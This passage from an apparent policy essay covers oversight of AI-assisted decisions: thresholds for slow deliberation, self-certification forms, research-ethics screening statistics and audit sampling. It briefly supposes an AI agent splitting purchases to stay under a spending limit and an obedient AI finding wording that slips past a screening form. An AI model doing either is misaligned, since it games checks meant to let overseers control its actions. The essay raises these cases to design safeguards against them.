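A single council's total might never reach the threshold for slow deliberation, even if a thousand councils together made the country dependent on one AI company, so someone also has to keep a national count. People may also split a large step into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and the law makes it a crime to divide a deposit to avoid the report. An AI agent's spending limit needs a similar rule, because an agent limited to $10,000 per purchase could otherwise make ten purchases of $9,900.

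### Principals who classify their own cases

A principal who wants to act quickly has a reason to call a decision reversible, small or uncontroversial. An obedient AI could help by finding the wording most likely to pass. The US Department of Health and Human Services faces this problem with exempt research. Its regulations let researchers decide that their own studies are exempt, but its guidance *Exempt Research Determination* recommends against this because of the conflict of interest. The guidance accepts that a university might let researchers answer a yes-or-no checklist, file it and start immediately, provided that the checklist gives accurate results.

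Ten universities tested something similar on 542 cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. Researchers answered questions in an online tool, which took them less than 15 minutes on average, and an ethics board judged each case separately. The tool flagged about 30% of the cases for closer review, for reasons such as involving children or prisoners. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested confusion about the definitions. In the 264 cases it processed fully, its decision matched the board's 81% of the time.

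The organizers thought agreement might have reached 94% if no universities had been stricter than the rules required and no researchers had misunderstood the categories. That estimate is generous, because such a tool has to guard against misunderstandings by the person filling in the form. The tool also failed to screen properly for sensitive information, such as reports of crimes, that could be traced to a particular person. The designers later added questions about this.

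At another institution, a self-certification form for telling research from routine quality improvement cut formal submissions by 30% in its first year and another 30% in its second, according to *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research*. This freed reviewers for other cases. These figures don't measure how many of the projects no longer submitted should have been reviewed.

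For AI, a form could require facts that others can check, such as whether a tested backup exists or how many people will lose a service, rather than a judgment of whether the decision is important. Auditors could then check a sample of the answers. A later audit can't undo an irreversible step, so someone who doesn't report to the principal should classify those steps beforehand. That person will still depend partly on what the principal tells them, as Stimson depended on Groves.

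### Importance that shows only in hindsight

Some decisions look routine to everyone at the time, so even an honestly completed screening form would not identify them as major moral decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early choices about technical protocols still shape the internet. At Los Alamos, the designers abandoned the underwater bomb because it was harder to build, and that choice helped make cities the target.

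Checking a small random sample of fast-tracked decisions can easily miss the important ones. Suppose an organization fast-tracks 10,000 decisions in a year, 20 of them are important, and it re-examines 2%. The chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20), assuming that reviewers recognize an important decision when they see one. Finding one is still valuable, because the organization can then move every decision of that kind to a slower track.

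Ji recommends keeping lasting records of the assumptions and values behind an AI system's recommendations, and giving people chances to revisit decisions based on them. If the benefits office had recorded that it expected to keep ten trained staff, a reviewer two years later could see that only three were left and ask whether to hire more. The council would pay for some staff it might never need, as Ithaca would have had to pay for trains that ran nearly empty in good weather.
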